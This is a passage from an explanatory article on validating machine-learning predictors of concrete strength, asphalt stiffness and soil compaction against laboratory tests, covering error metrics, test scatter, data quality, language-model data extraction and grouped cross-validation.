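# Validating Machine-Learning Predictors of Material Behaviour Against Laboratory Tests Before Using Them in Pavement and Structural Design

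## What the predictors estimate and how engineers would use them

Engineers design buildings and roads using material properties measured in laboratory tests: the stress at which a concrete fails, the stiffness of an asphalt on a hot day, the density to which a roller can pack a soil. These tests take from one working day to four weeks. For about three decades, researchers have fitted machine-learning models to past test results to estimate the same properties from a material's recipe or a few inexpensive measurements. A model that estimates a material property without a physical test is called a surrogate model. Whether an engineer can rely on the estimate depends partly on how closely it agrees with the test and partly on how it will be used, since sizing a column may require much more accuracy than choosing next week's trial batch.

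### Three laboratory tests

The compressive strength of concrete is measured by crushing cylinders. A technician fills moulds with fresh concrete, either 100 mm across and 200 mm high or 150 mm by 300 mm, and keeps the specimens moist at a controlled temperature. At 28 days a machine presses each one until it breaks. ASTM (2023), which publishes the usual American method, defines compressive strength as the maximum load divided by the cross-sectional area, expressed here in megapascals (MPa), or newtons per square millimetre. The test takes little labour, but its main drawback is the wait, since a contractor may have poured several more floors by the time the result arrives.

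Engineers design beams and columns using a specified strength, f′c, and the concrete producer aims for a higher average so that few test results fall below it. According to *CIP 35* (National Ready Mixed Concrete Association [NRMCA], 2014), about one test in ten falls below f′c even when the producer's target is right. The concrete fails the acceptance rules if the average of three consecutive tests drops below f′c, or if a single test falls more than 3.5 MPa short (more than 10% short for concretes above 35 MPa). NRMCA's *TIP 16* (2020) explains that design procedures rely on standard-cured specimens together with safety factors, so the cylinder does not need to measure the strength of the concrete in the building and is not intended to do so.

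Asphalt is stiffer in the cold or under fast traffic, and softer in the heat or under slow traffic. To measure this, a laboratory fixes gauges to the side of a cylinder 100 mm across and 150 mm high, then loads it in smooth cycles inside a temperature chamber. Peak stress divided by peak strain gives the dynamic modulus, |E\*|. *Performance Testing*, a course workbook from the US Federal Highway Administration, sets out a full series of tests at five temperatures from −10 to 54 °C and six frequencies from 0.1 to 25 Hz, thirty combinations in all. Engineers use the results to draw a master curve, which gives the stiffness at any temperature and loading rate within the range.

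The workbook lists about 43 hours for a closely related procedure on the same kind of machine, with four hours of hands-on work and most of the rest spent on preparation. The machine and its accessories cost about $110,000, according to FHWA's *Asphalt Mixture Performance Tester (AMPT)*, and operating them requires an advanced technician. FHWA describes the dynamic modulus as one of the primary material inputs to mechanistic-empirical pavement design, which calculates stresses and strains in the layers of a road and uses them to estimate cracking and rutting.

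The third test, the Proctor test, is used in earthworks. A technician compacts four to six specimens of a soil at different water contents with the same effort, dries them in an oven for 24 hours, and plots dry density against water content. The peak of the curve gives the maximum dry density and the optimum moisture content. The specification for an embankment or road base typically requires the contractor to reach 95% of that maximum density in the field. Youwai, Phutthananon and Kongkitkul (2026), in *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines*, estimate that one determination takes about a working day. Specifications require a new determination whenever the material changes, so the amount of testing grows with the variability of the ground and hardly at all with the volume of fill. Harder compaction also moves the peak to a higher density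 and a lower water content, so a predictor needs the compaction standard as an input as well as the soil's properties.

### From a table of past results to a prediction

A surrogate is fitted to a table of test results, with one row per result. Most columns hold the inputs, such as kilograms of cement and water, and the last holds the measured strength. A fitting algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the measured strengths. The developer leaves some rows out of the fitting and measures the model's errors on them. The model can then estimate the strength of a new mix from its recipe.

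The calculation uses only what the table's columns record about the material. If no column records the cement's chemistry, two concretes with identical quantities but different cements get the same estimate. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed machine-learning studies of cement and concrete and found that more than 90% of the datasets lacked such attributes of the binder.

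Researchers most often use I-Cheng Yeh's table of concrete strengths. Yeh, then at Chung-Hua University in Taiwan, published a neural-network study of concrete strength in 1998 and later gave the data to a public archive. The readme file, *Concrete Compressive Strength* (Yeh, 2007), lists 1,030 records with eight inputs: the age at testing, from 1 to 365 days, and the quantities of cement, water, coarse aggregate, fine aggregate, blast furnace slag, fly ash and superplasticizer. (Slag and fly ash are industrial by-products that replace part of the cement; superplasticizer lets concrete flow with less water.) *Comparison of machine learning techniques to predict the compressive strength of concrete* (Paixão, Penido and colleagues, 2022) reports that the records come from 17 sources, most of them Taiwanese research from 1987 to 1997. The original specimens varied in shape and size, so Yeh used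 published correlations to convert their strengths to equivalent values for a common cylinder.

The dataset is widely used largely because it is convenient. It has no missing values, its licence lets anyone reuse it with credit, and the file is only 122 kilobytes on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007). There were also few alternatives. Li and colleagues found that most concrete datasets in machine-learning studies hold fewer than 500 records, while the larger industrial ones are typically proprietary. Because strength depends on the ingredients in a strongly nonlinear way, the data are also a fair test of regression methods for researchers with no interest in concrete. *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) uses the dataset alongside California house prices, and *Semiparametric regression with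 stagewise empirical risk minimization* (2026) tests a new statistical estimator on it.

Yeh's 1998 paper analysed only 727 of the file's samples, and R Documentation's *Compressive Strength of Concrete from Yeh (1998)* notes that nobody can tell which ones the paper left out. Later scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the original. The file also has no column for the source study or laboratory, so a researcher who wants to hold out one whole study must first reconstruct where each row came from.

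Three families of model are common in this literature. The first is boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by simple conditions, such as whether the water content is above some threshold, and assigns a value to each final group. Boosting adds the trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The usual software is XGBoost.

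A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. Paixão and colleagues chose five hidden layers of 256 units each.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar recipes have similar strengths, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity in strength fades as recipes become more different. The estimate for a new recipe depends most on the measured mixes closest to it and includes a standard deviation, which is larger where measured mixes are sparse.

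### Measuring the error

Suppose four concretes broke at 20, 30, 40 and 50 MPa, and a model had predicted 23, 28, 41 and 46. The errors are 3, −2, 1 and −4 MPa. The mean absolute error (MAE) is their average size regardless of sign, 2.5 MPa. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The squares add up to 30 and average 7.5, so the RMSE is 2.7 MPa. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE.

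R² compares the same squared errors with those from guessing the mean of the test data every time. Here the mean is 35 MPa, and guessing it gives squared errors that add up to 500, so R² = 1 − 30/500 = 0.94. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing the mean scores below zero.

Now keep the errors exactly as they were and bring the four strengths closer together.

| Test data | Measured (MPa) | Predicted (MPa) | MAE (MPa) | RMSE (MPa) | R² |
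|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 23, 28, 41, 46 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| Narrow range | 32, 34, 36, 38 | 35, 32, 37, 34 | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.50 |

The model is as accurate in MPa as before, but it now improves less on a baseline that predicts the mean measured value for every concrete. R² = 1 − (RMSE/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the measured values in the test set. A developer can therefore raise R² without improving the model by testing it on a more varied collection of concretes.

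Published results on the Yeh data show the effect. Paixão and colleagues kept only the 28-day results between 15 and 50 MPa, which left 329 records, and their best model reached an R² of 0.83 with an RMSE of about 3.4 MPa. They compare this with an earlier study by Dao and colleagues on the complete dataset, which had a higher R² (0.89) but also a higher RMSE (5.46 MPa). Paixão and colleagues attribute the higher R² to the larger dataset and to easier predictions at early ages. Those factors may contribute, but the wider spread of strengths in the complete dataset is enough to explain how R² could be higher despite the larger error. The formula above implies a standard deviation of about 16 MPa in the complete dataset and about 8 MPa in the reduced set, where an RMSE of 5.46 MPa would have given an R² of only about 0.56.

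Soil data show the same pattern. When Youwai and colleagues predicted the maximum dry density of 38 soils from one source, the mean absolute error was 0.060 Mg/m³ and R² was 0.20. For 269 soils from a more varied source, the error was larger, at 0.105 Mg/m³, but R² was also higher, at 0.66.

Papers usually report scores of about 0.89 to 0.94 on Yeh's table. In a typical example, *Advanced Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Concrete Compressive Strength*, Nikoopayan Tak, Feng and Mahgoub (2025) compare several kinds of model and lead with the best R², 0.94 for gradient boosting. They had first removed 25 duplicate rows and then 94 more records as statistical outliers, many of them because of unusual ages. Many such studies also split the records randomly into training and test data, which tends to inflate the score because results from one mix can land in both.

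Average errors also don't show how large the worst errors are. The models of Paixão and colleagues had mean absolute errors of about 2 MPa but worst errors of 19 to 21 MPa. One concrete, with 436 kg of cement per cubic metre and an unremarkable water–cement ratio of 0.5, broke at 23.85 MPa when the models had predicted about 38.9 MPa. Overestimating strength in this way is dangerous, and a structural safety margin has to treat it differently from an equally large underestimate, but MAE, RMSE and R² don't distinguish between the two.

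### Verification, validation and four uses

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that the code is correct, for example that it converts pounds per square inch to megapascals properly, or that the water column in the dataset contains water values. Validation checks that the output matches physical reality closely enough for the intended use. Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" more narrowly, to mean scoring a model on data held back from training. A model can score well on that data and still not be valid for an engineer's intended use.

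Islam, Al Muzaddid and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale*, trained models on about 70,000 cylinder results from one large American infrastructure project and report a mean error of about 2.5% at 28 days. One of their nine inputs is the fracture type, meaning the shape in which the cylinder broke. A laboratory learns the fracture type only by breaking the cylinder, which also gives the strength, so nobody could supply this input in advance. The code may be faultless, and the model may still help someone audit old records. However, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to validation in biomedical and applied research, would class using this input as leakage, which it defines by the time of prediction, the target population and the intended use.

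The intended use therefore has to be defined first. Most of the uses that researchers and agencies propose fall into four types, which can be ordered so that each leaves fewer physical tests than the last to catch a wrong prediction before the structure is finished.

1. Ranking candidates: the prediction decides which materials a laboratory tests first.
2. Choosing trial mixes: the prediction decides which new recipes a laboratory casts and tests.
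3. Supplying a design input: the predicted value goes into the design calculation in place of a measured one.
4. Replacing an acceptance test: the prediction decides whether delivered material is good enough to stay in the structure.

Ranking and choosing trial mixes are both screening uses, because engineers still base the decision on the physical test. Youwai and colleagues intend their soil models for ranking sources of fill and for setting the water content of the first Proctor specimen. They rule out using the models for acceptance because, even in their most lenient trial, the mean absolute error was about 3.5% of the median density, while a specification that requires 95% of the maximum density leaves a margin of only 5%.

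*BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, trained on 533 strength measurements from 123 mortars and concretes, to propose trial mixes that should combine high strength with low carbon emissions. The laboratory casts these mixes, crushes specimens at five ages up to 28 days, and adds the results to the training data. The model's RMSE is 0.69 ksi, or about 4.8 MPa, with an R² of 0.94 on concretes of widely differing strength. An error of that size would be a problem in structural design, but in trial mixing a bad proposal wastes one batch and four weeks, and its test result improves the next round of proposals.

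A design input has no such automatic correction. UDOT, Utah's transportation department, took part in a project from January 2024 to August 2025 that estimates the dynamic modulus master curve from two simpler asphalt tests, for use at the most demanding input level of the American pavement-design software. The design guide behind the software already accepts stiffness estimates based on the volumes of binder, aggregate and air in the mix. But if the estimate is too high, the calculated strains will be too low and the road may be too thin. Unless someone measures the stiffness later, the error may go unnoticed until the road cracks.

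Acceptance is the hardest use to justify, because an acceptance test is meant to find bad batches. A surrogate that uses only the recipe predicts the same strength for a good batch and a bad one, since both have the same recipe on paper. Islam and colleagues, who propose their approach for automated quality control, also include site readings such as air content, temperature and slump (how far a cone of fresh concrete settles). These readings would reveal some faults, such as extra water, but miss others, such as a poor delivery of cement. Current practice is cautious even with real cylinders. Under *CIP 35*, breaking a cylinder at 7 days may help to detect a problem, but the result is not grounds for rejecting concrete whose strength requirement applies at 28 days.

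## The laboratory test as the reference measurement

A model's measured error is the difference between its prediction and a laboratory result, and the laboratory result also contains error. Two concrete cylinders from the same batch rarely break at the same load, and the difference is usually larger when they are tested in different laboratories. This scatter limits how accurate any model can appear in a fair test.

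### Repeatability, reproducibility and bias

NRMCA's *What is a Precision Statement?* (2020) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is the scatter among single-operator results, which ASTM (2024) defines as those from tests on identical specimens with the same apparatus over a relatively short time. Reproducibility is the scatter among results from different laboratories on the same material. It is normally larger because laboratories also differ in technique, machine calibration and specimen handling, all of which King (2025) lists as sources of variability in *Precision and Bias for SAM and Resistivity Test Methods*. Test standards express both as a standard deviation or as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

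Bias is a systematic difference from the true value, and measuring it requires a reference material with an accepted value. No such material exists for concrete strength, so the American highway agencies' version of the cylinder test includes no statement on bias, as King notes. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Compressive Strength of Cylindrical Concrete Specimens* (2023) warns that strength is not an intrinsic property of concrete made from given materials, since it also depends on the specimen's shape, mixing, moulding and curing. If one laboratory's cylinders always break 5% low, a model trained on its results will also predict 5% low, and only a comparison with other laboratories can reveal the bias.

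### How much the tests scatter

Standards convert the scatter into a limit on the difference between two results. The difference between two independent results, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and 95% of differences fall within about 2.8σ. The American Society of Concrete Contractors (ASCC, 2022) gives the limit between two laboratories testing concrete cylinders from the same sample as 14% of their average. Dividing by 2.8 gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 5%. Two competent laboratories could therefore report strengths almost 5 MPa apart for the same 35 MPa concrete.

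Accredited Finnish laboratories test a shared concrete every year and compare their results. The Finnish magazine Betoni's *Round-robin tests 2024* (2025) reports a coefficient of variation of 3.7% among 15 testing units, with three clearly erroneous results excluded. Betoni's *Round-robin tests 2025* (2026) reports 2.6% among 12 units.

Caltrans, California's transportation department, sends laboratories stone, sand and cement with instructions, and each laboratory mixes its own concrete. *Portland Cement Concrete (PCC) Laboratory Proficiency Testing Report* (Hailemichael, Lee and Bhattacharya, 2025) gives strength results from 179 laboratories, with a coefficient of variation of 7.8%. Caltrans accepts any result within two standard deviations of the mean, so a laboratory can be almost 16% from the mean and still pass. One laboratory reported 32.1 MPa, compared with a mean of 24.8 MPa, and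 then 8.3 MPa when Caltrans sent it materials for a retest.

Results from routine commercial testing can scatter even more. *Impact of compressive strength test variability on concrete embodied emissions* (Mahjoubi, AzariJafari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 824 truckloads of one mix. The CV was about 6% in the producer's laboratory and as high as 13% in outside laboratories. Each truckload went to only one laboratory, so these figures include real differences between truckloads. But even for one plant's output of a single mix with nearly constant cement content, the averages from four outside laboratories ranged from about 33 to 37 MPa.

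| Exercise | What the laboratories shared | Laboratories | Mean (MPa) | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betoni, 2024 cylinders | The same fresh concrete | 15 | 34.6 | 3.7% |
| Betoni, 2025 cylinders | The same concrete | 12 | 41.1 | 2.6% |
| Hailemichael and colleagues, 7-day cylinders | Raw materials and instructions | 179 | 24.8 | 7.8% |
| Mahjoubi and colleagues, site cylinders | The mix design | 5 | not stated | about 6% to 13%, within each laboratory |

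The Californian exercise is probably the closest match for a surrogate that predicts strength from a recipe, because a table like Yeh's pools concretes that different laboratories batched and mixed themselves, and the Finnish figures leave out that variation. The match is imperfect because 28-day results may scatter differently from 7-day ones.

In *Precision of the dynamic modulus and flow number tests*, Bonaquist (2011) developed precision statements for the dynamic modulus test on asphalt. An evaluation of 34 field mixtures that UDOT collected in 2007 and 2008 reported good repeatability, with a coefficient of variation below 15%. Stiffness results may therefore vary more within one laboratory than cylinder strengths do between laboratories.

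AASHTO re:source (2016), an American programme that assesses materials laboratories, refers readers to ASTM standard D698 for the interlaboratory study behind the Proctor test's precision statement. Youwai and colleagues describe their model's mean absolute error in optimum moisture content, 1.87 percentage points, as comparable with the test's reproducibility between laboratories. If they mean that the standard deviation between laboratories is about 1.87 points, the model is roughly as good as a second laboratory. If they mean that 1.87 points is the limit on the difference between two laboratories' results, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 points, and the model is several times less accurate than the test.

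### The error floor

Let t be the average strength that many laboratories would report for a concrete. One laboratory reports y = t + e, where e is a random test error with standard deviation σ, and a model predicts p. The measured error is then

y − p = (t − p) + e

If the test error is unrelated to the model's own error, the squares add on average:

(measured RMSE)² = (model's RMSE against t)² + σ²

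A perfect model would still have a measured RMSE of σ.

Paixão and colleagues' best model had an RMSE of about 3.4 MPa on concretes with strengths between 15 and 50 MPa. In the middle of that range, a CV of 5% gives a test standard deviation of 1.6 MPa, which leaves a model error of 3.0 MPa. With the Californian CV of 7.8%, the standard deviation is 2.5 MPa and the model error is 2.3 MPa. Test scatter could therefore account for about a quarter to a little over half of the squared error.

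R² has a matching ceiling of 1 − (σ/s)², where s is again the standard deviation of the measured strengths. With s = 8 MPa, as in that dataset, the ceiling is between 0.90 and 0.96. It is much lower when the strengths vary less. For deliveries of a single 35 MPa mix with s = 3 MPa, test scatter of 5% limits R² to about 0.66.

If a model's error is clearly below the floor, it needs an explanation, and one possibility is leakage. If a copy of a test record is also in the training data, the model can reproduce that record's test error along with its strength. An input that the laboratory observes only during the test can have a similar effect.

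Averaging is a less worrying explanation. Suppose repeat specimens within a laboratory have a CV of 3% and differences between laboratories add a further 4%. A single specimen then has a total CV of √(3² + 4²) = 5%. The average of three specimens from one laboratory has a CV of √(3²/3 + 4²) = 4.4%, because averaging reduces only the variation between specimens. A developer who applies the single-specimen figure to averaged data will set the floor too high.

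The error floor is also lower when all the data come from one laboratory, because that laboratory's practices affect the training and test results alike. Repeatability, the scatter within a single laboratory, then sets the floor, but an engineer who sends specimens to another laboratory should expect a larger error.

The model of Islam and colleagues has a mean error of about 2.5% at 28 days. For normally distributed test errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8σ, so a CV of 5% would imply a floor of about 4%. A lower floor is reasonable here because the records come from a single project and a second accredited laboratory tested only about 20% of the samples. But the model also uses fracture type as an input, which may lower the error too, and the mean error alone can't show how much is due to fracture type and how much to low test scatter.

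### Cubes, cylinders and cores

Many countries crush cubes instead of cylinders. A cube breaks at a higher stress because friction against the steel plates restrains its ends, and in a squat specimen the restraint reaches most of the height. European strength classes therefore give both values. C35/45 means a characteristic strength of 35 MPa on cylinders and 45 MPa on cubes. If a dataset lists a cube result as a cylinder result, the strength is too high by roughly a quarter, and a model trained on such records will tend to overestimate cylinder strength.

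Multiplying every cube result by a fixed factor removes most, but not all, of this error. The cylinder-to-cube ratio is 0.81 in class C30/37 and 0.78 in class C35/45, and individual concretes vary further. In the 2025 Finnish exercise, 11 units also tested cores drilled from the same C35/45 concrete and reported them as cube strengths. Betoni gives their average as 45.5 MPa, which the class ratio would convert to a cylinder strength of 35.4 MPa, but the moulded cylinders averaged 41.1 MPa. Drilling and the way the concrete hardened also affect a core, so shape is not the only cause of this difference. The core results also scattered much more, with a CV of 8.3%.

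Yeh's table has no column for the original specimen shape, so nobody can correct its shape conversions from the file alone. Li and colleagues instead keep the specimen's volume and height-to-width ratio as model inputs, so they can estimate the effect of shape when they fit the model.

### Soil records that cannot be true

Compaction data, unlike strength data, can be checked against a physical limit on a soil's density at a given water content. A compacted soil consists of solid grains, water and air. Rolling can squeeze out air, but at a given water content the soil is densest when water fills all the space between the grains. On a plot of density against water content, these densest states form the zero-air-voids line.

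Let Gs be the specific gravity of the grains (their density relative to water), ρd the dry density in Mg/m³ and w the water content as a decimal. Taking the density of water as 1 Mg/m³, the void ratio, or volume of voids per volume of solids, is

e = Gs/ρd − 1

The degree of saturation, the share of the voids that water fills, is

S = w·Gs/e

S cannot exceed 1, so ρd cannot exceed Gs/(1 + w·Gs).

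An illustrative record has a maximum dry density of 1.92 Mg/m³ at an optimum moisture content of 15%, but no reported specific gravity. With an assumed Gs of 2.68, e = 2.68/1.92 − 1 = 0.396 and S = 0.15 × 2.68/0.396 = 1.02. The record would be impossible because the water would need more space than the voids provide. But with a Gs of 2.75, S is 0.95 and the same record is acceptable.

Youwai and colleagues applied this check to 8,242 soil records after converting them to common units and definitions. They also set broad limits on density, water content and minimum saturation. Together, these criteria removed 969 records (11.8%), of which 914 were above the zero-air-voids line. The removal rate was 5.7% for records with a measured specific gravity and 14.8% for those that needed a substitute value, the median of 2.68. Changing the substitute to 2.60 raised the overall rate to 19.8%, and 2.75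 lowered it to 8.2%. The 5.7% is therefore the better guide to how often published records are wrong, and much of the excess above it may come from assuming the wrong specific gravity.

A record can pass the screen and still be wrong. The retained records had an average saturation of 0.815 at the optimum. For a soil with that saturation, a Gs of 2.68 and an optimum moisture content of 13%, the recorded density could be almost 6% too high before it crossed the line. The screen would not catch a density that was too low, because that error would move the record away from the line.

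Calculating saturation can also identify a missing unit. The largest source, the US Long-Term Pavement Performance programme, had a density column with no unit, and only one of the two plausible units gave sensible saturations.

Copied records are harder to detect by checking for physically impossible values, because a copy of a possible record is also possible. The authors excluded two public deposits, with 502 records between them, that met all their formal conditions for inclusion. In both, each apparently genuine specimen was followed by about nine near-copies that differed only in the fourth to sixth decimal place. A random split of such data would put near-copies of most test records into the training set, which could push the error far below the floor.

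The authors also extracted 2,746 records from articles and theses, nearly as many as the 2,854 in their final dataset. Only 3.7% of the extracted records gave the fines content (the share of silt and clay), and none gave the compaction energy. Without the extracted records, a boosted-tree model had an R² of 0.819 for density and 0.783 for water content. Adding them lowered these scores to 0.536 and 0.467, respectively. Part of the drop may come from having to predict the added records, but the result still shows that a larger dataset can be a less reliable reference.

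### Extracting concrete data with language models

Most test results for concrete are scattered through journal articles, and copying them by hand is slow. Li and colleagues used large language models to read 278 papers on concretes containing cement substitutes such as fly ash or slag. They used separate steps to find the relevant tables and passages, expand abbreviations, convert units and combine the data into one record per result. This produced 10,313 records, of which 8,979 remained after cleaning.

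To measure accuracy, the researchers extracted 3,015 records by hand from 58 of the papers. They scored 17 language models by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of available values that the model finds, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.98. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to build the database, scored 0.97 overall, with 0.96 for strength, 0.94 for mix quantities and curing conditions, and 0.89 for specimen dimensions, where it sometimes picked a sentence about a different test. The researchers accepted any number within 5% of the hand-extracted value, a tolerance as large as the standard deviation between laboratories.

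Some of the mistakes were large. Given a superplasticizer dose of 0.5% of the binder mass, a model sometimes multiplied the mass by 0.5, so a mix with 400 kg of binder was recorded as having 200 kg of admixture instead of 2 kg. In another case, a cement fineness of 0.56 m²/g became 5.6 m²/kg instead of 560 m²/kg. Values ended up in the wrong columns when tables had several levels of headings. The abbreviation "FA" was also ambiguous, since it could mean fly ash or fine aggregate. The researchers caught many such errors by checking extreme values and each mix's total mass and water-to-binder ratio. They also removed about 260 duplicates, typically results that the same group had published in more than one article.

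Some errors were in the papers themselves, including wrong units and values assigned to the wrong material. Omissions were more common. Nearly 30% of the papers did not report binder properties in a table, 36% did not state the curing conditions explicitly in the text, and 16% did not state the specimen dimensions. Some of these papers only cited a testing standard, which may permit several options. The researchers filled the gaps with typical specimen sizes and median curing conditions. Newer language models may make fewer reading errors, but they cannot recover a curing temperature that a paper does not report.

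### What each record should contain

Youwai and colleagues ask that future soil datasets include the compaction standard, a measured specific gravity, and the laboratory and study behind each test. The standard matters because leaving compaction energy out of the inputs raised the mean absolute error from 0.058 to 0.162 Mg/m³ on 66 soils compacted with the heavier, modified Proctor effort. The most serious gap is the laboratory's identity. None of their sources publishes it, so nobody can use those data to test a model on results from a laboratory that was absent from its training data.

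The table extends these requests to all three tests. Every value also needs a unit and a note on whether it was measured, converted or assumed.

| | Concrete strength | Asphalt dynamic modulus | Proctor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Study, laboratory, mix, batch and specimen identifiers; test date | Study, laboratory, mix, batch and specimen identifiers; test date | Study, laboratory, site and sample identifiers; test date |
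| Material | All ingredient quantities; chemistry and fineness of each binder | Aggregate grading; binder grade, source and content | Grading; plasticity limits; measured specific gravity |
| Preparation | Specimen shape and size; curing temperature, humidity and age | Compaction method; specimen size; air voids; ageing | Compaction standard; mould size; treatment of oversize stones |
| Result | Strength of each specimen before averaging or shape conversion | Stiffness of each specimen at each temperature and frequency | Density and water content at every point on the curve, as well as the peak |

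## Random splits, grouped splits and mixes the model has never seen

A developer needs the study and mix identifiers in that table to choose which records to hold back for testing. Most published studies ignore them and use a random split, which assigns each record to the training or test set by chance. Records of concrete and soil are not independent, because one mix supplies results at several ages and one laboratory supplies dozens of mixes. A random split therefore puts related records in both sets. The measured error then applies to materials that the training data already cover, and an engineer should expect a larger error for a new mix.

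### One mix tested at four ages

Suppose a laboratory casts one mix and crushes specimens at 3, 7, 28 and 90 days, with these illustrative results.

| Age (days) | Strength (MPa) | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | Training | Test |
| 7 | 27 | Training | Test |
| 28 | 38 | Test | Test |
| 90 | 45 | Training | Test |

Under the random split, a model can predict the 28-day result without learning any general relationship between ingredients and strength. The mix's exact quantities, say 342 kg of cement and 171 kg of water, may occur nowhere else in the data, so a decision tree needs only a few branches to isolate the mix's other three records. A straight line between the 7-day and 90-day strengths on a logarithmic time scale gives 36.8 MPa at 28 days, only 1.2 MPa too low. Under the grouped split, the model has to estimate the strength from other mixes. If concretes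 with similar recipes typically reach 31 MPa at 28 days, an estimate based on them is 7 MPa too low.

Such leaks are almost certain in a table with several ages per mix. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer randomly divides the records into five parts, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the other four. If a record has three siblings from the same mix, at least one of them will be in the training data about 99% of the time, since 1 − (1/5)³ = 0.992. *Comparison of machine learning techniques to predict the compressive strength of concrete* reports that only 419 of the 1,030 records in Yeh's table are 28-day results, and it uses only those. This prevents leaks between ages, but mixes from one source can still appear in both the training and test data.

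A simple equation shows how much the siblings can help. Let f(x) be the average strength of all concretes with recorded inputs x, including age. One test result is

y = f(x) + m + e

where m is the amount by which this mix departs from the average and e is the test error. The departure might come from an unusually reactive cement or from the laboratory's way of mixing. None of the recorded inputs explains m, but every result from the same mix contains it.

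Suppose m has a standard deviation of 5 MPa and e has one of 2 MPa. If the training data include three other results from the same mix and m is the same at every age, a model can estimate m from their average, and its RMSE is about √(2² + 2²/3) = 2.3 MPa. For a new mix, even a model that reproduces f(x) perfectly has an RMSE of √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 MPa. Collecting more records with the same columns won't lower that figure. The developer would need another input, such as the cement's fineness, or an early test on the new mix. If the engineer will have a 7-day result, the model can use it, but it should be an input, and the model should be tested on mixes for which it has no other test results.

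### Copies, publications and laboratories

Records can also be related without sharing a mix. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, Han and Zhou (2026) measured several kinds of relation separately in an archive of 23,620 experimental solar cells. Of these, 62.3% had exactly the same recorded recipe as at least one other cell. Han and Zhou built a lookup table that returned the median efficiency of a cell's duplicates in the training set, or the overall median if there were none. When they reproduced the random-split test used to evaluate the best published model, the lookup table had a mean absolute error of 2.934 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 2.936 for the published model.

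They then kept related cells on the same side of the split. The error of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, rose from 1.97 points under a random split to 2.41 with duplicates together, 2.85 with whole publications together and 2.96 with whole institutions together. Part of this rise could have come from test cells being less like the training cells, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with the same test cells, the same number of training cells and no duplicates across the split. Allowing other cells from the same publication into the training set lowered the error by 0.215 points, and allowing cells from the same institution lowered it by 0.106, although the model's inputs did not include the publication or institution.

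A model that isn't told the source of a record can still exploit it if the other inputs identify it. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained models to guess the author, journal and year behind each record from its chemical description, and the models did much better than chance on five materials datasets. Jablonka then trained further models to predict the material's property from those guesses alone. For identifying the most efficient tenth of solar-cell materials, the model using the guesses had an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for a model that used the composition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because answering "no" every time would also be right for 90% of the materials. The result for light-emitting molecules is more persuasive. The model using the guesses predicted emission wavelength better than the mean did, though less well than a model using the chemical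 description. For battery capacity, it did no better than the mean. The shortcut therefore exists in some datasets, and each dataset needs to be checked for it.

Keeping records with identical inputs on the same side of the split stops exact copies from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it only partly prevents leakage in concrete data. Records of one mix at two ages have different inputs if age is an input, and two mixes from the same paper nearly always do, so these related records can still end up on opposite sides of the split.

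### Grouped cross-validation, step by step

A grouped split puts each family of related mixes entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The developer also has to keep test data out of every calculation made before fitting the model, such as filling in missing values.

1. Decide what will be new when someone uses the model (a mix, a laboratory or a whole data source) and label every record with its group at that level.
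2. Deal the groups, not the records, into folds of roughly equal size. In a leave-one-study-out test, each study is its own fold.
3. Set one fold aside. Using only the remaining records, calculate the values that will fill gaps, the means and standard deviations for scaling, any limits for removing outliers, and the choice of inputs.
4. Tune the model's settings, such as the depth of its trees, by dividing the training groups into inner folds and comparing errors on those. Keep groups whole here too, and repeat the calculations of step 3 inside each inner training set.
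5. Refit the model to all the training groups with the chosen settings.
6. Apply the stored gap-filling values and scaling to the fold set aside, predict its results and save the predictions.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until every record has one prediction from a model fitted without its group.
8. Calculate the MAE and RMSE from all the saved predictions together, and then for each group. Score a baseline that always predicts the training mean on the same records.
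9. Fit the final model to all the data by the same procedure.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to get wrong, and mistakes there can greatly inflate the measured accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with random labels, where no model could really do better than 50%. Choosing the inputs using all 60 cases before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, but choosing them inside each training fold gave 51.7%. A median or a scaling factor usually leaks much less than a choice of inputs, but calculating it inside the fold takes almost no extra work.

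Pooling the predictions in step 8 gives the most weight to the groups with the most records, while averaging the groups' errors weights every group equally. The two results can differ greatly when one source supplies most of the records, so a developer should report both. The number of groups also matters, because a thousand records from ten laboratories provide only ten pieces of evidence about how the model will perform on data from an eleventh.

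### Alkali-activated concrete, one study at a time

Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal (2026), in *Machine Learning for Alkali-Activated Concrete*, applied a leave-one-study-out test to alkali-activated concrete, which uses little or no Portland cement. Its binder is mainly slag and fly ash, which harden when mixed with a strong alkali. They took 963 mixes with a 28-day strength from a public compilation of the literature. Because they used only one age, any leakage had to come from relations between different mixes.

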